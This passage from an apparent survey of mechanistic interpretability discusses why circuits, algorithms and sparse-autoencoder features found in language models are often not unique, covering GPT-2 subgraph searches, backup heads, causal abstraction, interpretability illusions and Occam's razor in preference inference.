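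Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big for them to check every possible circuit, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce those layers' output. Each can be joined to the unaltered earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits. The result is good evidence that the ambiguity persists with realistic data, but weaker evidence that it persists in larger networks, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks.

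### Two subgraphs of GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but finding two very different circuits for the same task is enough to show that the task's circuit isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find such circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, which is to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the name that appears once a higher probability than the repeated name.

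Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. The search gives each edge a score, which sets how likely the edge is to be kept, and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent. It favours subgraphs that answer correctly, have few edges, and leave the rest of the network unable to do the task. Edges outside the subgraph transmit zeros, so the subgraph has to work alone. (Chen and colleagues call a subgraph that can do this a sheaf.) Having found one subgraph, they searched again with an added penalty on overlap:

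L = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e that the earlier subgraph used.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, lₑ is an edge's score, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is roughly the expected number of reused edges divided by |E|.

The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both answer every prompt correctly. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found subgraphs that overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, the penalised search found pairs of subgraphs that were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

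The subgraphs look much more alike if we compare components instead of edges. They have 64% of their attention heads and MLP blocks in common, though each uses about 70% of the components, so random choices would overlap by about 54%. They differ mainly in which connections they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks even for unrelated tasks, and that removing one task's circuit harms performance on another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit. It also reports that circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples of it. Whether two circuits count as the same therefore depends partly on whether we describe them in terms of edges, components or neurons.

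### A small shared core

Chen and colleagues next ran the penalised search 20 times. The resulting subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 appeared in all 20. Even without the penalty, 20 searches had only 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches are not converging on a common core.

Their own figures are evidence against this. Twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, but these share 11. Those 11 edges alone can do the task with over 90% accuracy. The other 900 or so edges in a typical subgraph add less than ten percentage points, yet the overlap measure gives each of them the same weight as one of the 11. Two subgraphs can therefore differ in most of their edges while depending on the same few for most of their performance.

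Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 edges and found a subgraph of just three that reaches 86.7% accuracy. One edge runs from the input to the first MLP block, one from that block to an attention head in layer 10, and one from that head to the output. They argue that even this core has no indispensable part, because cutting any one of the three edges in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. Cutting any two reduces it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model chooses the wrong name more often than the right one. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three, they found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the task.

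The search succeeded without the three edges once they split the prompts by template. The repeated name comes first in one template ("Brian and Justin … Brian") and second in the other ("Jason and Dustin … Dustin"). For each template alone, they found sparse, accurate subgraphs that avoid the core entirely. They infer that the core seems essential only because researchers treat two tasks as one.

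However, splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the second name in one template and always the first in the other. A subgraph can therefore answer every prompt correctly from position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. These subgraphs may be doing something simpler than the original task, in which case they aren't alternatives to the core.

The episode also shows how much the circuit researchers find depends on what they count as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over all the examples in a dataset and return one circuit, without checking that the model processes every example in the same way. If the model handles the two templates differently, the averaged circuit may blend two mechanisms.

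### Colliding sums

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect language models to have many circuits for a task. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and that ten edges add the amounts 1 through 10. There are 252 ways to choose five of these edges but only 26 possible totals, from 15 to 40, so at least one total must come from ten or more different sets of edges.

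In the general version, an edge affects many numbers at once: every relevant output score on every prompt. Let D be the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt, so that each edge has a list of D effects, none larger than B. The argument assumes that a subgraph's output is the full model's output plus the sum of its edges' effects, with a small error. It then divides the space of possible sums into cells of width δ. For subgraphs with s edges, the number of cells is at most

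(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more subgraphs than cells, two subgraphs must fall in the same cell, and their summed effects differ by at most δ on every score. If a cell is crowded enough, it must also contain two subgraphs with few edges in common, because only a limited number of subgraphs can overlap heavily with any given one. Finally, if the model always prefers its answer by a margin of at least γ, changing every score by less than γ/2 can't change the answer.

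The counting argument doesn't prove that the model has two faithful circuits. It shows only that two subgraphs have nearly the same output, and both could be wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that the subgraphs' scores stay close to the full model's, which is most of what they needed to prove. They also add up the effects of separate edges, which is a risky approximation for subgraphs that leave out about 97% of the network, because it is meant for small changes.

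The argument still suggests that requiring a subgraph to match more of the model's outputs would reduce the ambiguity. If only the scores of the two names matter, each prompt adds 2 to D. GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible next tokens, so if a subgraph has to match all of these scores, a single prompt brings D to about 50,000. There are then at least 2 to the power of 50,000 cells, but 32,500 edges have only 2 to the power of 32,500 subsets, so the argument no longer guarantees any collisions.

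### How much depends on the test

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. They used Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, and repeated the search from different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when they scored the search only on the task's answers, and 0.340 when they required the circuits to match the model's full output distribution. On a task about completing Python documentation, the same change raised the lowest overlap from 0.109 to 0.344. A stricter standard of faithfulness removes much of the variety, but the least similar circuits still overlap by only about a third.

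The values that replace the removed edges also affect how much the circuits overlap. ACDC, an older method, removes unimportant edges one by one, and its result depends on the arbitrary order in which it examines the heads in a layer. When Chen and colleagues filled the removed edges with activations from a different prompt, the circuits from different orders shared 174 of 608 edges (29%). When they used zeros, the circuits were six times larger and shared 302 of 6,951 edges (4%).

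Zero may be a value that a component never takes in normal use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure how extreme an ablation is. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let a component's activation be a on the one being tested and a′ on the other. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations and Δ be a′ − a. Setting the activation to v is then a dose of

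λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose the activation is 3.0 on a true statement and 2.6 on a false one. Then the midpoint m is 2.8 and the difference Δ is −0.4, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of −14, which puts it 14 times as far from the midpoint as a complete swap does.

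In one case, the choice of replacement values changed the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that zeroing 12 neurons in a small Qwen model cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the answer depended on. There was no sign that it also removed information specific to the question.

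The three-edge subgraph probably works because of an unnatural state of this kind. An attention head normally weights the words it reads by comparing queries with keys, but this subgraph keeps only the edge that supplies the content to be read. With no input to its queries or keys, the head must attend equally to every word so far, so its output is an average over the prompt in which the repeated name counts twice. This head, number 7 in layer 10, is known to lower the scores of words it attends to, so it would lower the repeated name's score more and leave the other name ahead. If so, the subgraph finds the answer by a crude form of counting. In the intact model the head attends selectively, so the three edges would not show how the model normally does the task.

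Some of the differences between circuits may also come from the search rather than the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that optimisation-based methods are random and sensitive to their settings, and recommends checking whether findings recur across random seeds. It also observes that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because many behaviours have redundant pathways. When a search can include several hundred edges but only a few matter, many of its choices can be arbitrary.

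Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, where 20 subgraphs had only 39 edges in common out of 11,470. But those subgraphs needed more than twice as many edges as the ones in GPT-2 and reached only about 80% accuracy. In other kinds of experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in five Pythia models that differ in structure but work on one another's inputs, and Yavuz found separate groups of neurons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that can each change an answer. The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

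### Backup components

A network can also have more than one way to do a task because some parts compensate when others fail. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's original lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

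When part of a model is knocked out, other parts can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across model families and sizes on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot the original effect, and it varied a good deal between prompts. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's internal signal before the output, and part to small sets of neurons.

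Backups don't by themselves make the explanation of the undamaged network ambiguous, because one can say that the name movers perform the task and the other heads take over if they fail. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that their subgraphs are all present and active when the model runs normally. Their main test can't establish this, because it cuts about 96% of the network's edges. That is much heavier damage than removing three heads, and a subgraph made up largely of backups could pass.

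A second test removes a subgraph's edges and runs everything that remains. Accuracy falls to 46.2% without one of the two subgraphs and 45.8% without the other, so each contains something the rest of the model depends on. But removing one subgraph leaves all but 96 edges of the other in place, and that other subgraph scored 100% when it ran alone. Either the 96 shared edges are vital or the rest of the network interferes. If the shared edges include the three-edge core, their loss would be enough to explain the drop, since cutting just two of the core's edges reduces accuracy to 31%. The test therefore doesn't show that the intact model uses the unshared parts of both subgraphs.

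Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one if researchers examine each component only in the intact model. The two can have the same activations and gradients, and no effect when ablated. Researchers can tell them apart only by removing the part that the backup stands in for.

Gong and colleagues propose a method that does this. It ablates each candidate head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is disrupted.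 In eight models other than GPT-2, adding the heads the method selected improved circuits more than adding the same number of random heads.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups are dormant at all. They propose that a component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose applied to some earlier component and "own" is what the later component would contribute if the earlier one carried no signal. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight: it pushes against the earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier one releases that push. Suppose "own" is 2 and γ is −2. In the intact model λ is 1, so the contribution is zero and the component looks dormant. When λ falls to 0, the contribution rises to 2, and the component seems to have come to the rescue, although its response to the earlier signal is the same as before.

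If a component switched on only after damage, its response would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues looked for this pattern in four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components and directions downstream of the main signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at doses halfway between these, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

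That leaves three heads unexplained, and the other results come from a single task. But the seven backup heads that fit are already part of how the undamaged model produces its answer, not a second mechanism that starts only when the first fails. A circuit that leaves out one of these heads because ablating it changes nothing is missing two influences that cancel each other.

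## Different algorithms and features read from the same activations

Researchers who agree on which part of a network performs a task can still disagree about what that part computes. In the small XOR networks, one can read the same neuron as NAND or NOR by moving the boundary between 0 and 1. Larger networks leave more room for disagreement because a variable may correspond to a combination of many neurons, and there are many ways to combine them.

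### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a widely used standard for claiming that a network implements an algorithm. It requires the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way when matching parts of both are changed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends it as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. An example adapted from that paper shows how it works.

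The task takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄. The output is 1 if both questions have the same answer and 0 otherwise. One algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and B₂, which is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network's first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

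Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The later layers compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and y = 0 counts as an output of 1.

The alignment map pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄. Each variable is 1 when its two neurons have equal activations. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the algorithm outputs 0. To test B₁, we replace its value with the one it has on another input that begins 1, 0. B₁ becomes 0, which equals B₂, so the algorithm's output changes to 1. We make the corresponding change in the network by copying h₁ and h₂ from its run on the other input. This raises a from 0 to 1, and y falls from 0.01 to 0, so the network's output also changes to 1. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every such swap, that is, if the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

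A different algorithm computes B₁ and the final answer but never computes B₂. We can still work out B₂ from those two values, because it is 1 exactly when they are equal. Geiger and colleagues show that recoding the variables in this way turns one algorithm into the other and preserves the effects of interventions, provided that we translate the interventions too. The algorithms are rival explanations if each variable must have its own place in the network, but not if we allow any reversible recoding. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under matched interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

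In the example, each variable has its own neurons. Language models seem to store much of their information in directions that run across many neurons, so researchers first use an invertible function φ to turn a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers, φ(h). They assign some of these numbers to a variable. To intervene, they compute φ(h) for two inputs, swap the assigned numbers, convert the result back with the inverse of φ, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers usually require φ to be a rotation, so that each variable occupies a direction or a flat subspace.

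### Unrestricted alignment maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every answer must be reachable from some activation. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

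These assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If every input produces a unique activation, the activation identifies the input, so a flexible enough φ can compute any variable from it and store that variable in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse of φ must return an activation from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. Such an activation exists because every answer is reachable. The map itself can therefore perform the algorithm's computation, whatever the network does.

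The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues found close matches even when it couldn't. They trained a small network on a version of the equality task above. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer held those variables there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

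The next experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learn this task, yet non-linear maps gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training began. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only once training was complete.

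That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

Testing the map on new cases offers some protection. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, and its construction amounts to extreme overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. But the maps that matched untrained models generalised to new sentences containing names from the training set, so the protection depends on how much the test cases differ from the training cases. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the most promising basis for a standard.

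Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. Early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. For neural networks, researchers usually require the map to be linear. This is practical because most components begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they can directly use information that lies along a direction. But linearity is still a hypothesis about how networks encode information, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly. A failed linear alignment could therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variables in a form that a linear map can't recover, which is another instance of Duhem's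 problem.

### Dormant pathways

Even a map restricted to a single direction can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the signal. The first also varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

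Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

h_patched = h + (d·h′ − d·h)d,

where h′ is the activation on the other input. Suppose we run the network on 3 and patch from a run on 5. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), so the patched activation is (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Copying the third neuron would have given the same output. The patch works because it turns a difference in the first neuron into a change in the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a dormant pathway instead of the one the network uses.

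Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal that marks which of the two name positions to avoid. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries this signal in each of two places: the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the model's running sum after that layer. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that has no effect on the block's output. The block's 3,072 neurons feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. They also removed the part of the running-sum direction that the name movers don't read.

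| What the patch replaces | Fall in the right name's lead: MLP block | Fall in the right name's lead: running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name leads on average. In the running sum, all three patches have similar effects, as we would expect if the model uses the direction. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on activity that doesn't affect the block's output, and patching the entire activation slightly increases the right name's lead. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also found directions that made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, change its answers about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, although patching the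 entire MLP activation had a negligible effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also argue, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*, that a genuine representation needn't be at right angles to the dimensions that later layers ignore. The direction the model uses can therefore have a part that those layers ignore.

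The three-neuron network supports this objection. Its activation along d is x/√2, and the output gives that direction a weight of √2, so the direction contributes exactly x to the output. The rest of the activation, (x/2, −x/2, x), contributes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0, so in these coordinates d accounts for the whole output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, and that the distinction is artificial in this network. They answer that in a transformer the same rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with the running sum, which are different components.

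Wu and colleagues' objection shows that we can't dismiss a direction just because part of it has no effect downstream. But it doesn't explain why copying the whole MLP activation fails to move the signal, and that failure is better evidence that the intact model doesn't rely on that block. Either way, the patch predictably changes the model's output, so it can be useful for controlling the model even if it doesn't show how the model normally works.

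*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that a model does use, but for different purposes. Suppose a language model has one direction that distinguishes male from female subjects and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. If "man" scores −1 on the gender direction and "woman" scores +1, patching along the direction halfway between the two moves the activation by 1 along the verb direction. The model then seems to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although this choice doesn't depend on gender in English. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a link if the two directions exist and separate their cases clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

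They created this link in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Nobody would propose that the model uses gender this way, so the error is harmless there. It is less obvious in their second case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. One plausible algorithm for addition has a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should turn 91 into 81. Rotations couldn't find the variable, but the more flexible map did. In the two dimensions it used, one direction separated the sums that need a carry from those that don't, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, as they do in GPT-2, but the result is hard to reconcile with the model normally carrying the one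 there. The same method could also change the answer by amounts other than 10.

### Features that depend on the random seed

DAS tests variables that researchers have already proposed, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without proposing any. This small network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many researchers hope that the model uses these features. If it does, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same ones.

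Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only the random seed that sets their initial weights. The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so they paired the features of two autoencoders to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder direction, which detects it, and its decoder direction, which writes it back, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). By this measure, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

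The share of features unique to one autoencoder fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

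In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the studies used different models and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features using only their decoder directions.

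Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did much more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for those features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

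Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. We can describe any position on a flat map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west, and neither description is more correct. To see whether autoencoders face the same choice, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted well for another's. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way, but where one does, we can identify the subspace but not the individual features within it.

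Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of autoencoder. The autoencoders above keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. An older type, which penalises the total amount of feature activity, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but it captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the fixed-number type. High agreement doesn't prove that the features belong to the model, since a training method could produce the same arbitrary choice every time. Agreement collapses when the autoencoders are trained on an untrained network, which is some evidence against this.

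### Models that perform equally well

Random seeds affect the training of the models themselves, too. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for cases in which several models fit the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations of it. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

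where L measures a model's error on the data, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. If we want to know how one particular network works, the other members of the set aren't rival answers. They become rivals if we use a network's explanation to draw conclusions about the data, such as which symptoms predict a disease.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much explanations vary among networks with near-best accuracy. They trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying either the initial weights, the order of the training data or the random dropping of neurons during training. They then compared pairs of near-best networks that gave the same answer to the same input, using four standard methods to estimate how much each part of the input had contributed. The parts estimated to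 matter most could still differ between the two networks.

A larger Rashomon set didn't necessarily mean more disagreement. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer networks with near-best accuracy, because accuracy varied more, but those networks often disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, they also generally agreed least about which inputs were most important. The source of randomness made less difference on images. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations vary. The explanation methods also score only the inputs, so two networks with the same scores could still compute their answers differently.

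To compare the computations, we need a way to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation is a sufficiently accurate abstraction of the network, and they call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for approximate equivalence, they define the distance between two interpretations as the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

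Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called Congruity, uses samples. It creates variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which shouldn't change the algorithm. It then checks whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the other network. Activations count as similar if a linear function can convert one set into the other with little error. Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side and scores a point whenever the variant from the same network is closer. With s points after n rounds,

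Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and Congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count its entries. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

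On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same algorithm.

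The test still depends on choices that the rest of the evidence casts doubt on. To create variants of a language model, researchers must already know which components lie outside its circuit, and different searches can return different circuits. The comparison also assumes that linear functions capture the relevant similarities. Sun and Toneva's theorems link similar activations to equivalent interpretations, but the link weakens if an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, or, in the extreme case, describes only a network's inputs and outputs. The definition of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow all of them, then by Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, so all those algorithms count as equivalent.

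## Choosing the simplest hypothesis

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the usual advice is to choose the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, motivates many practices in the field, such as looking for circuits with few edges and requiring alignment maps to be linear. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and which hypothesis is simplest can depend on the measure.

### Description length

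The most general measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a chosen language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string that repeats "ab" a thousand times has a very short program, whereas the shortest program for a typical random string of the same length is about as long as the string. No program can compute K(x) for every x, but compressing x gives an upper bound.

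One can favor shorter hypotheses by giving each a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the prior. Enough data usually outweighs such a prior, but not within an equivalence class, because its members predict the data equally well. If one member is ten bits shorter than another, it starts out 1,024 times as probable and stays that way however much data arrives.

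Those ten bits depend on the language. A program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so changing languages changes K by at most the length of an interpreter. This limit is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large, and most interpreters are much longer than ten bits.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. Suppose it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and equal numbers of them give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x and expect 0. But

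f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits too, and f₂(0) is 9.

One reason to prefer f₁ is its lower polynomial degree, but degree is a poor measure of simplicity for the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which takes one short line of code. Any preference among hypotheses can be presented as a preference for simplicity, because some code describes a hypothesis with prior probability ν in log₂(1/ν) bits, rounded up. Someone who gives f₂ a probability of 1/4 can therefore choose a code that describes it in two bits. The past success of simple hypotheses does not justify preferring simple ones either, since expecting the next problem to resemble earlier ones is itself a bias that needs defending.

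Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure simplicity relative to the information a person already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play needs only the title to reproduce it. The researchers prove that an ideal predictor that favours simplicity in this sense does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival already contains information about the data. This is a strong guarantee about prediction, but it doesn't help us choose between hypotheses that make the same predictions.

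### Planners and rewards

The standard results on inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

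Knowing π in every state doesn't rule out any reward, because every R is compatible with π if the planner returns π regardless of its input. For example, the corridor agent's reward may favor the right-hand room while its planner is very bad at getting there. Watching the agent in more environments can narrow down its reward if the planner is known, but not if the planner can be anything.

The regret of a policy is the gap between its expected return and the best achievable return. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Observation rules out no reward, so that reward might be the one held by the person the machine is trying to act for, and the consequences could be serious.

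We can usually avoid impossibility results of this kind by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here because three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about an agent that goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and goes left anyway |
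| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | It wants to do exactly what it does |
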